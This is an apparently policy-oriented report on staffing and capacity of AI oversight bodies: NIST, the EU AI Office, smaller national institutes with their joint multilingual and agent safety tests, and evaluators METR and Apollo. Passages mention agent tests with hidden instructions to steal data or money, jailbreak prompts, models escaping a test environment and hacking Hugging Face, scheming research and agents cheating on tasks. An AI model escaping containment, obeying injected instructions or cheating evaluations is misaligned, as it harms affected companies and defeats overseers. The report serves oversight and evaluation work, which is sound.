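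The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories from $844 million to $729 million, and the House version would cut it slightly further. This matters because the center depends on the rest of NIST. NIST's *New Report* introduces the center's guide to the statistics of AI testing, which it wrote with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. According to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026), NIST lost more than 700 positions in the year after Trump took office. The laboratory lost about 89 people, almost a quarter of its staff, and has 289 left. Its director said AI and other priorities would still get adequate resources, but even if the center gains forty employees, it could lose some of the colleagues it now consults for free.

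The laboratory's encryption staff check products that protect government data, and the 30 most recent checks took an average of 348 days each. David Hawes, who manages the programme, said that the queue would be much shorter if the programme had not lost people. Hiring could reduce this delay, unlike the trouble at the center in 2026.

IFP also suggests ways to fund the center without a larger appropriation. NIST could move funds from its other laboratories, or Congress could create a foundation through which companies and charities would support the institute's work. The foundation could pay for fellowships, but if AI developers became major donors, the center would depend on them for money as well as for access to their models.

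Obernolte is sponsoring a bill that would establish the center in law. Congress could use the bill to specify whom the director reports to, who may dismiss the director and on what grounds, and which findings the center must publish. Those rules would protect the staff equally well whatever its size.

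## The European AI Office and the call for 160 or 200 staff

The European AI Office has legal powers that its British and American counterparts lack. It is part of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, which created it in January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The office enforces the AI Act, the EU's law on AI products and the models behind them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel developers to answer questions, and the Commission can fine those that refuse.

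Critics say the European AI Office has too few people to use its enforcement powers. Its two enforcement units had 71 people between them when those powers took effect. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for over 200 staff in the two units, and a group of think tanks wants 160 by 2030.

### What the office has to do

National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but only the AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and be built into many products. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models and assess the risks. The Commission's list of such risks, quoted in Fortune (2026), includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental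 rights.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three increasingly severe powers. The office can demand documents and information from any developer of a general-purpose model. If the answers are inadequate, or its panel of scientists raises a formal alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The developer must then provide access, including to source code. If the office finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

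The AI Office needs different staff for each of its powers. Lawyers can draft a request for information, but engineers are needed to notice when the reply avoids the question. An evaluation needs testers and secure machines. A large fine needs investigators and lawyers who can defend it in court, probably against a company with a larger legal team.

Amendments to the Act have also widened the office's remit. It now supervises AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported that the office planned to hire 53 people for this work and for a sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can try out products. Those recruits would do little to relieve staff who were already overstretched.

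The office has an easier job than AISI in one respect. The Act leaves routine testing to developers, so the office doesn't have to test every important model in the days before release. It can choose which developers' claims to check and take longer to check them.

### Which headcount is which

Published figures for the office's staff range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they count different groups.

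| Date | Staff | Who the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 140 | Planned size of the whole office |
| December 2024 | About 85 | Whole office, with about 30 working on the AI Act |
| Mid-2025 | More than 100 | Whole office |
| About September 2025 | More than 125 | Whole office |
| Between April and August 2026 | More than 140 | Whole office, with over 40 in the safety unit |
| Late July 2026 | 36 | Safety unit |
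| About 1 August 2026 | 71 | Compliance and safety units together |
| September 2026 | About 40 | Safety unit |
| During 2027 | About 40 more | Additional posts expected in the two units |

The whole-office figures include many people who don't work on enforcement. data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* lists six units. Four work on robotics, health, AI for social benefit, and innovation policy. The other two are the compliance unit, which investigates breaches, and the safety unit, which studies the risks of the most advanced models. The European Commission's count of more than 125 includes administrative assistants. The plan for more than 140 staff, reported in May 2024 by the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*, also covered the whole office. The office took about two years to reach that size.

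The best measure of enforcement staff is the figure of 71 in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 for what is evidently the safety unit, which leaves about 35 for compliance. The Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) treats the 36 as the entire European enforcement team and so leaves out about half of it.

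Figures for the safety unit's staff differ slightly. Before the powers took effect, the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Some may have left by late July, or the Commission may have included secondees or trainees whom the lower figure omits. The New York Times put the unit at about 40 in September, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument about 160 or 200 staff.

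The Commission also said that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds. If the unit had 41 people, at least 21 of them did. AISI had 23 technical researchers in early 2024, when it was already testing unreleased models.

### How Voss arrived at 200

*Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) called for more than 200 staff in the compliance and safety units by the end of 2025. Voss had helped negotiate the AI Act and thought the Commission was not keeping its side of the agreement. In December 2023 it had promised 80 extra staff for the Act, which he already considered too few, and a year later only about 30 people were working on it.

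Voss took the number from the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had promised that this team would have 200 people by the end of 2025, and Voss wanted the same ambition for AI. He added that the office needed experts on every systemic risk, on the market and on the law, but he didn't estimate how many of each.

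The comparison is reasonable, because the same Commission enforces both laws against some of the same companies. But 200 was a target for the platform team, and nobody had shown that a smaller team would fail. The team's main duties began in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter. Christoph reports that cases against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others followed, none of which led to a fine in the first year. The team was still growing towards 200 at the end of 2024, so a smaller staff was apparently enough at least to open the early cases.

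Christoph also points out that the platform team could draw on years of experience enforcing European competition law. A newly recruited AI team of the same size would have less of that experience and would also need to understand how developers train and test models, so the AI Office might need more people per case. But it might have fewer cases, because only a few companies develop the most advanced models.

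Voss's comparison with Britain is weaker. He wrote that AISI had over 150 staff and therefore five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight. That compares all of AISI's staff, including those in policy and operations, with only the 30 AI Office staff assigned to the Act. AISI had less than twice as many staff as the whole AI Office.

His best evidence is the delays. Companies had waited months for a template for describing their training data, and the Commission had opened its consultation on banned uses of AI only three months before the bans applied. A shortage of staff is a likely cause of late guidance, which suggests that 30 people were too few for the work of late 2024. The delays do not show that the office needed 200, and by August 2026 the two units already had more than 60 people.

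### How the think tanks arrived at 160

The figure of 160 comes from the think tank Pour Demain. According to Christoph, Pour Demain said in a report that the office's projected staff and budget were inadequate for the enforcement ahead, and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. AI Founders reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts then repeated the demand in an open letter to the Commission. Neither account gives a calculation for the figure, so it has to be tested against what is known of the office's work.

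*European Artificial Intelligence Office*, an encyclopedia article, divides the work created by the AI Act into 130 items: 39 tasks for setting up governance, 39 pieces of secondary legislation, 34 categories of enforcement and 18 later reviews of the law. This count doesn't show how many staff the office needs, because one item may take an official a week and another may occupy a team for years. The 39 governance tasks were also due by August 2026, so some of the people who worked on them should now be free for enforcement.

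The figure of 160 looks like a judgement about how much supervision Europe should have, since it doesn't follow from a comparison with other regulators either. The platform team's target was 200, and AISI has about 250 staff though it has no law to enforce.

Any minimum staff size depends on a judgement about how many contested cases the office must be able to pursue at once. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that routine supervision and specialist cover take 60 people and each contested case takes another ten. The present staff of 71 could then pursue one case at a time, and the 111 or so expected after the next round of hiring could pursue five. A staff of 160 could pursue ten, and 200 could pursue fourteen.

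The deadline also suggests that 160 is a target and not a minimum. If a smaller office could not do the job, the think tanks would have little reason to press for more enforcement over the next three years. Yet Pour Demain signed another open letter in the autumn of 2026 that urged EU leaders to enforce the Act in full.

The gap is smaller than the headlines suggest, though its size is uncertain. If the Commission fills the 40 new posts and nobody leaves, the two units will need about 50 more people to reach 160. But the think tanks' figure covers only general-purpose models, and the compliance unit also has other work. If half of that unit works on other parts of the Act, the office now has about 54 people on general-purpose models, and the gap is over 100 before the new recruits arrive.

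The autumn letter makes a more useful demand, which is that the EU should be able to verify what developers declare about themselves, for example about computing power and test results. Its signatories argue that the Act's strictest duties rest on these declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The office can show that it meets this demand by repeating a test whose score a developer has published. With good access, 36 people may be able to do that, and even 160 may fail if they lack enough computers.

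### The Commission's answer

After Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview's hacking ability, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU was technically able to enforce its rules. Virkkunen's reply is her fullest answer on capacity. She gave the numbers for the office and its safety unit and pointed to help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had offered access to the model. She also said that from August developers would have to supply information and, where necessary, access.

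The EU maintains that the Act is strong enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or bans, as AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the law is weak, but it does not address the complaint about staff, because a company has less reason to write an honest risk assessment if it expects nobody to read it carefully.

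The decision to advertise about 40 more posts is a better reply. The new posts would enlarge the two units by more than half, which suggests that the Commission also thinks 71 staff are too few for the work to come. The Commission has not published its own estimate of how many people enforcement requires.

### Why posts stayed empty

Creating posts has been easier than filling them. Around September 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, bringing the total to 160. In 2026 the Commission still put the total at more than 140, so the office had probably missed that target.

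Pay is one reason the AI Office has trouble hiring experts. The publication Transformer found recent vacancies offering between $55,000 and $120,000 a year. EU staff pay little tax, so these are good salaries by most standards, but they are far below what AI companies offer. The Commission's rigid pay scales also give the Office less freedom than AISI has to raise an offer for a particular expert.

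Hiring also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. In a unit of 36, appointing one or two people from each country would fill every post, however unevenly Europe's few experts on frontier models are spread among those countries. Many of these experts have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris, which have more AI jobs than Brussels.

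The most senior technical posts were among the slowest to fill. More than 100 days after its launch, the office had neither a head of the safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, the Centre for Future Generations contrasted this with the American institute, which had hired the well-known safety researcher Paul Christiano in about the same time. Applications for the adviser's job closed in December 2024, and by August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford. The size of the budget can't explain such a long vacancy, since the Commission had already decided to pay for the job.

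The office attracted some strong candidates. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and others came from Google and AISI. But at least two people left the office for AISI in 2025. In a unit of about 40, losing two people could remove most of the expertise on one risk. Authorising 160 posts would not prevent such losses unless the Commission also hired faster and paid specialists more.

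### The first requests for information

The office used its new powers for the first time on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of general-purpose models received a document titled "Simple request for information", with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks. His firm represents such developers, and he describes the office's approach until then as very cooperative.

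Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had sent questions to some developers of the most advanced models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. It left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them for months. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not replying.

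A separate set of questions, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. Such requests let a small team reach many companies with little work, because one lawyer can draft questions for all of them. Reading the answers takes longer but is still manageable. If each reply took one person two weeks, thirty replies would take 60 working weeks, or a little more than a year of one person's time. The work takes longer when a company disputes the questions or gives a misleading answer.

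By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent safety incidents. Uuk lists questions about how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The best-known incident was in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Four months is a long time to still be collecting basic facts, although the Commission must already have had some information, since it was asking for more.

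The Hugging Face incident exposed a limit that hiring can't remove. The New York Times found that the law was unclear on the incident, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from a Chinese business news service, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. More inspectors in Brussels would not have learned of it sooner. The office's new whistleblowing channel might alert it to the next incident, if an employee uses it.

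All of these steps were requests for information. The autumn letter urged the Commission to move on to evaluations, withdrawals and fines, so its signatories evidently believed this had not yet happened.

### Few cases and outside experts

A small regulator can still influence companies it never investigates if they fear being next. Christoph thinks this happened with the Digital Services Act, when platforms that might have treated the law as a formality saw the Commission pursue their rivals.

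Whether pursuing a few cases can deter AI developers depends on the fines. Suppose that a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could save €20 million by skipping some of its safety work, and that the office can catch one offender in ten. If the developer expects the maximum fine of €300 million, its average cost is €30 million and it does better to comply. If the office usually imposes a tenth of the maximum, the average cost falls to €3 million and skipping the work is more profitable. An office that can pursue only a few cases therefore has to win them and seek large penalties, which companies fight hardest.

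Under the Act, a developer in talks with the office can promise specific changes, which the Commission can make legally binding and then close the matter. This could save a small team years of litigation, but an overworked team might accept vague promises in order to finish.

The office also has to choose the right cases. The Commission has said it will place more trust in companies that signed its code of practice for general-purpose models and send more requests to those that did not, such as Meta. This saves effort, but signing is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and both had serious incidents in 2026. The office can also choose cases based on complaints, which AI Founders expects a small team to rely on. Complaints are likely to work well for copyright, where victims can recognize their own books and pictures, and badly for a biological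 risk that no outsider has noticed.

The office can get specialist knowledge from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met shortly before August 2026. The panel can raise the alert that allows the office to evaluate a model, and its members can carry out the evaluation. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, described its role to national representatives in November, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). If each expert gives one day a month, the panel adds the equivalent of about three full-time staff to a unit of 36, and national authorities can ask for the experts' help too.

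The panel is therefore most useful for filling gaps in the staff's expertise. The office said its technical staff were particularly strong in cybersecurity, so it may have few people who know about nuclear materials or political persuasion. A panel member could tell it whether a developer's biology tests are sensible without joining the staff. For longer work the office would need contractors, and Christoph warns that there are even fewer qualified independent evaluators than staff in the safety unit. The office would still need its own people to check the contractors' results, because the Commission has to defend any decision based on them.

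The team that enforces the Digital Services Act could take on some of the AI Office's work, since the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under that law. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, recommends that the two teams link their risk assessments. The Digital Services Act team could deal with harm to children or elections caused by the way ChatGPT works, but it could not tell OpenAI how to train a model.

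Outside help cannot make up for a lack of political will. The New York Times reported in September that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to step up regulation, because of the possible economic and geopolitical consequences. Even Voss now complains about more than staff numbers. In the autumn of 2026 he said that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology.

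Evaluating a frontier model would test the office's capacity harder than any questionnaire. AISI's record suggests that the safety unit has about enough technical staff to do this, if it also has the computing power and access to the model. It is much more doubtful that the unit could evaluate several models a year while the compliance unit fought their developers in court, and this is the strongest argument for a larger staff.

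## Smaller national institutes and shared testing

The European AI Office belongs to an international network of ten government AI institutes. Some of the other members have only about thirty staff, or borrow researchers from existing public bodies. Together they have produced useful work on languages, test methods and guidance for businesses. Whether they are large enough depends on what a country wants from its institute, because testing a frontier model takes more people than understanding a test someone else has run.

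### Six institutes and one dated headcount

Of the institutes in Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and Australia, only Japan's has a reliable staff figure. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* reports that the institute had roughly 30 staff in December 2025, when a draft government plan called for "immediately" doubling that number. According to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*, the prime minister wants an institute about the size of Britain's, which has around 200 people. A July 2026 presentation by the Japanese institute, J-AISI (2026), describes its three teams but gives no headcount, so it is unclear how much the institute has grown.

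For the others, budgets are a better guide. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the Centre for Future Generations, reports C$50 million over five years for Canada and a S$50 million grant that set up Singapore's centre in 2022, before it took on the role of a safety institute. The technology blog hey.paris reports A$29.9 million for Australia. In late 2024, *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, from the American think tank CSIS, estimated that the more established institutes had about 20 to 30 staff each. That range was already too low for Britain, so it is weak evidence of staffing in Singapore or South Korea.

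| Country | Structure | Staff or budget | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Secretariat inside a government technology agency, with 12 ministries and 5 public bodies taking part | About 30 staff, December 2025 | Guide to red-teaming; free test software, September 2025 |
| Singapore | Existing research centre at a university | S$50 million to set up the centre, 2022; no reliable headcount | Moonshot test software; leadership of two joint tests in 2025 |
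| South Korea | Part of a government-funded research institute | No reliable figure | Experiments on how a model's size and settings affect its safety, 2025 |
| Canada | New institute | C$50 million for 2024–2029; no reliable headcount | Analyses of models' answers in Cantonese and Farsi, 2025 |
| France | Partnership of existing research and measurement bodies | No reliable figure | A cyber benchmark and new scoring instructions, 2025 |
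| Australia | Existing government researchers, then a new institute from 2026 | A$29.9 million, announced November 2025; no reliable headcount | Tests in Mandarin and tests of hacking ability, 2025 |

If an employee costs C$300,000 a year, Canada's C$10 million a year would pay for 33 people if all of it went to staff. Australia's funding would pay for about 25 people at A$300,000 a year each if it had to last four years. Its institute advertised for specialists in five subjects: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control, influence on the public, and wider risks to society. An even split would put five people on each subject, leaving no one to handle contracts or computers.

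The thirty people at Japan's institute also work with 17 ministries and public bodies, which is fewer than two staff for each. The executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo, so the headcount probably overstates the working time available.

Australia took part in joint tests before it had an institute. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) credits researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO. A country that already employs capable computer scientists can start testing without first setting up a dedicated organisation.

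### Specialising and sharing software

A small institute can do its work more easily if it narrows its remit. Canada has worked on languages that its own experts speak, while France and South Korea have tried to improve test methods. Japan has set up working groups on healthcare, robotics, data quality and certification, whose members come mainly from private companies. These members know how businesses use AI, which an institute of thirty people could not learn alone. But the institute still needs staff who can tell when a company's advice is self-interested.

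Small institutes can also use test software from elsewhere, such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot. Japan's institute, J-AISI, built its own. According to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), businesses had struggled to turn the institute's written guides into test questions, so the institute released a free tool that does this. About ten companies then joined a taskforce to suggest improvements.

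Three governments maintain software for testing AI. Japan could perhaps have met the same need by writing questions for Inspect or Moonshot instead of building its own tool. But an institute that has built a tool understands how scores can go wrong, which helps it interpret other people's results.

### What the joint tests found

The network first met in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Britain coordinates the network, which has published three joint tests. In late 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

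In November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a pilot joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Britain, Singapore and the United States did the testing, and the other members gave input of an unspecified kind. The test used three benchmarks, one of which covered 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

In February 2025 the network tested whether models' safeguards work outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Members translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the prompts, an AI model judged the answers, and people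 who knew each language checked its judgments.

On average, the human scorers found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Scores were slightly lower in most languages than in English. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time.

The AI judge disagreed with the human scorers in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9% of cases in Japanese. Often a model opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice, and the judge accepted the warning as enough. One prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained how to do it and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge passed this answer, but the human scorer did not.

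Knowledge of local law also changed some verdicts. The Canadian scorers noticed that one prompt, meant to elicit copyright infringement, concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Eliot's copyright in Canada expired at the start of 2016, so helping with the request would not have infringed copyright there. A central team could easily have counted that answer as a failure.

In July 2025 the members turned to testing AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that two unnamed models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The members had added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks were requests to commit fraud. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file containing hidden instructions to steal data or money. A third group consisted of ambiguous or risky requests, such as a request to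 post several tweets, one containing a password.

The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These scores make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The differences between languages are also uncertain, because with 156 tasks and a single run, chance alone could move a score of 46% by about eight points in either direction.

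Two AI judges disagreed with the human scorers in 23% and 28% of cases on average, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, the judges classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The French team had noticed that the scoring instructions required the judge to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. They wrote a version without that step and tried it on a model they hosted themselves. The change should prevent errors like the one with the stolen accounts, and making it required careful reading more than a large staff.

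South Korea varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and ran the tests five times at each value. It found no significant effect on safety. Larger models were generally safer than smaller ones, with one unexplained exception in the fraud tasks.

According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, Australia, Britain and the European AI Office tested the hacking ability of two open models in a separate part of the July exercise. They used two public benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes. The agents also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate their ability.

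Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record what each member did. The table summarizes their records for the two 2025 exercises.

| Member | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran the language tests | Led and ran the fraud and data-leak tests |
| Britain | Led and ran the cyber tests | Led and ran the cyber tests |
| Japan | Helped lead; translated prompts; ran its own tests in Japanese | Checked the English scores; translated and scored Japanese |
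| Australia | Ran its own tests in Mandarin | Ran cyber tests; checked the English scores |
| South Korea | Scored Korean answers; translated cyber tasks | Ran its own tests of model size and settings |
| France | Supplied a cyber benchmark; scored French answers | Supplied tasks; ran its own tests with new scoring instructions |
| European AI Office | Commented on the cyber analysis | Ran cyber tests |
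| Canada | Translated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi | Translated and analysed Farsi; read records of cyber tests |
| Kenya | Scored and analysed Kiswahili | Wrote ten fraud tasks; analysed Kiswahili; read records of cyber tests |
| United States | Commented on the cyber analysis | Did not take part |

The July report names 70 contributors. Japan had the fewest, with three, and Australia the most, with fourteen. About four came from the European AI Office, which ran its own cyber tests. A handful of people can therefore run existing benchmarks on an open model, at least when a larger institute has designed the exercise.

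The members ran the joint tests to improve their methods, not to inform decisions about a model's release, and the models used in the pilot and the February exercise were already public. By October 2026 Adan and colleagues could find no later joint test by the network. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a renewed focus on the science behind evaluation, and in 2026 the members published a document on best practice. Shared testing can be much faster, as when Britain and the United States assessed Kimi K3 within a week of its release, but both already had teams and test networks.

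### Pooling staff or keeping national experts

CSIS argues that the institutes should divide research according to their strengths to avoid repeating each other's work. Larger institutes would take on more responsibility, and newer ones would contribute in specialised ways. Araujo and colleagues record a related criticism, that safety institutes may duplicate the work of existing national bodies, such as those that write technical standards.

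Combining small institutes could free many staff for testing. Suppose ten institutes have thirty staff each, and six people in each handle contracts, security and computers, which makes sixty in all. If a single institute of 300 could do the same work with twenty, the other forty could test models.

Companies would also benefit because, as CSIS points out, proving a product safe by ten countries' different measures is often prohibitively expensive. Microsoft helped fund the CSIS paper, but the point about cost is sound.

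Institutes will find it harder to divide testing by risk than by language. CSIS acknowledges that the law may prevent institutes from sharing sensitive information about models. A partner can also change its priorities. The United States helped lead the pilot in November 2024 but did not take part in the exercise eight months later. If the other members had relied on it for all their work on biological risks, they would have had to find new experts or go without.

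Adan and colleagues are more worried about who controls the tests. Kenya wrote its own fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them, and no public record shows that Kenya has the right to run them again. The records also don't show Canada, a much richer country, running a model in any of the exercises. The reports may leave some work out, and both countries may have chosen their roles. Still, a country that has only translated and scored cannot assume it could repeat a test whose result it doubted. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of each exercise.

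Some questions will also go unanswered unless a country investigates them itself. According to hey.paris, Australia's institute should find out how the AI systems in its government services cope with Indigenous names and regional accents. A pooled institute in London or San Francisco would have little reason to prioritise this. The site also says Australia must find a speciality that makes it useful to the network, so national expertise is compatible with a division of labour.

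Countries should probably concentrate the expensive testing of frontier models in a few places, while each keeps enough experts to question the results. The copyright error and the AI judges' mistakes in Japanese and Kiswahili are good evidence that each country needs such experts. Concentrating the testing depends on developers, who may give one government access to a model and refuse another.

### Enough people to read a test

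A state can make informed use of other people's tests if its experts can tell whether a test is sound, whether the result applies in their own country, and what the government should do about it. Experts reading AISI's Zero Energy results, for example, would have to notice that the models' safeguards were off and that a setup error had given the models extra access. A minister who didn't know this might prepare for the wrong threat.

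About a dozen people could probably do this. Eight would be specialists, two in each of four risk areas, a level of staffing that kept the yearly chance of a gap to about 15% in the earlier calculation. Two engineers could repeat published tests on open models, and two others could deal with ministries and foreign institutes. A country with good universities might manage with fewer by asking professors to read the reports. In the February exercise, about four Canadians were enough to analyse two languages and find the copyright problem.

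Testing an unreleased frontier model takes more resources. AISI began with 23 technical researchers, a large budget and the developers' cooperation, and the tests have become harder since. Japan's institute, J-AISI, has about 30 staff, many of whom must work on standards, guidance and coordination. In March 2026 it still listed developing in-house evaluation capability as a future task. With 60 staff, it might have a technical team as large as AISI's first one.

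Japan would also need access to the models. A June 2026 draft of Japan's AI plan, written with Anthropic's Mythos in mind, promises closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. Such cooperation may matter more for Japan than hiring the next thirty people.

Singapore comes closest to being a full tester. It ran models in all three joint exercises, and Centre for Future Generations credits it with red-teaming a frontier model by 2024. Australia, France and South Korea have shown that they can run and adapt tests on models they can obtain. Japan has done so on a smaller scale, in Japanese. It is also well placed to act on findings, because a council led by the Cabinet Office brings its institute together with the ministries that would have to respond. Canada has no record of running models, but it has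 read others' findings carefully.

The evidence that these institutes are informed readers covers only some of the risks. Neither exercise in 2025 had a section on biological or chemical weapons, where a government would most need help judging an alarming claim. A government could test whether its institute can provide that help by asking it for a written critique of a published biology evaluation. This would take a few weeks and require no access to the model.

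## Independent evaluators with a few dozen staff

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, has about as many technical staff as AISI had when it began testing unreleased models. It belongs to neither a government nor an AI developer. METR and Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, provide the best evidence that small organisations can do credible work on frontier models. Both concentrate on a few risks and need developers to give them access to models.

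### Staff at METR, Apollo and elsewhere

In November 2026 METR's website listed 25 technical staff and seven people in operations, in addition to its leaders and policy staff. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. It is funded mostly by donations and has taken no money from AI companies, though companies let it use their models for free. Its donors include AISI, which is awkward because AISI planned to have METR review its work after the July 2026 incident. METR's policy is to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove.

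Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Its announcements give only partial headcounts. Apollo Research (2024) reported five new full-time staff in six months and said that fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reported three people in a new San Francisco office, where Apollo hoped to have more than ten by the end of the year, and described further hiring in London. Apollo's staff also work on policy and on Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents, so even a full headcount would overstate how many people can test a model.

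Most AI safety organisations are smaller than METR. The EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, which draws on a 2025 survey of the field, gives about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work at 68 active organisations, or about nine each. At most 24 could have had 25 or more technical staff, because 24 teams of 25 would account for all 600 people, so at least 44 were smaller than METR's present technical team. The survey covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so it probably misses many university groups.

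These figures show that donors will support organisations of nine people, but not whether teams that small do sound work. Judging that requires looking at what particular teams have produced.

### How METR measures AI agents

One of METR's main projects measures how long a task AI agents can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Agents usually work several times faster than human experts, so the horizon measures how hard a task they can complete, not how long they can run.

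METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs in all, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the agent should complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

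Task length only roughly predicts whether a model will succeed. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Staff have to learn how a new model behaves, choose the software that gives it tools, and restart runs when the infrastructure breaks. They also search for cheating, partly with language models, and several people review each suspicious run. Most of this work is checking, which a team must do for its findings to be reliable.

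### Revisions to the time horizons

METR has corrected its measurements openly. In January 2026 it enlarged its set of tasks, fixed or removed some that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on, and replaced its own test software with AISI's Inspect. METR (2026) re-estimated the figures for 14 of the 33 models it had measured, and the new figures generally fell within the old margins of error. Outsiders can check the analysis because METR publishes its code and data, although it keeps some of the tasks private.

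In March METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less (METR, 2026). METR had originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a 20% cut amounts to little more than two months of progress, so the error was too small to change the overall trend.

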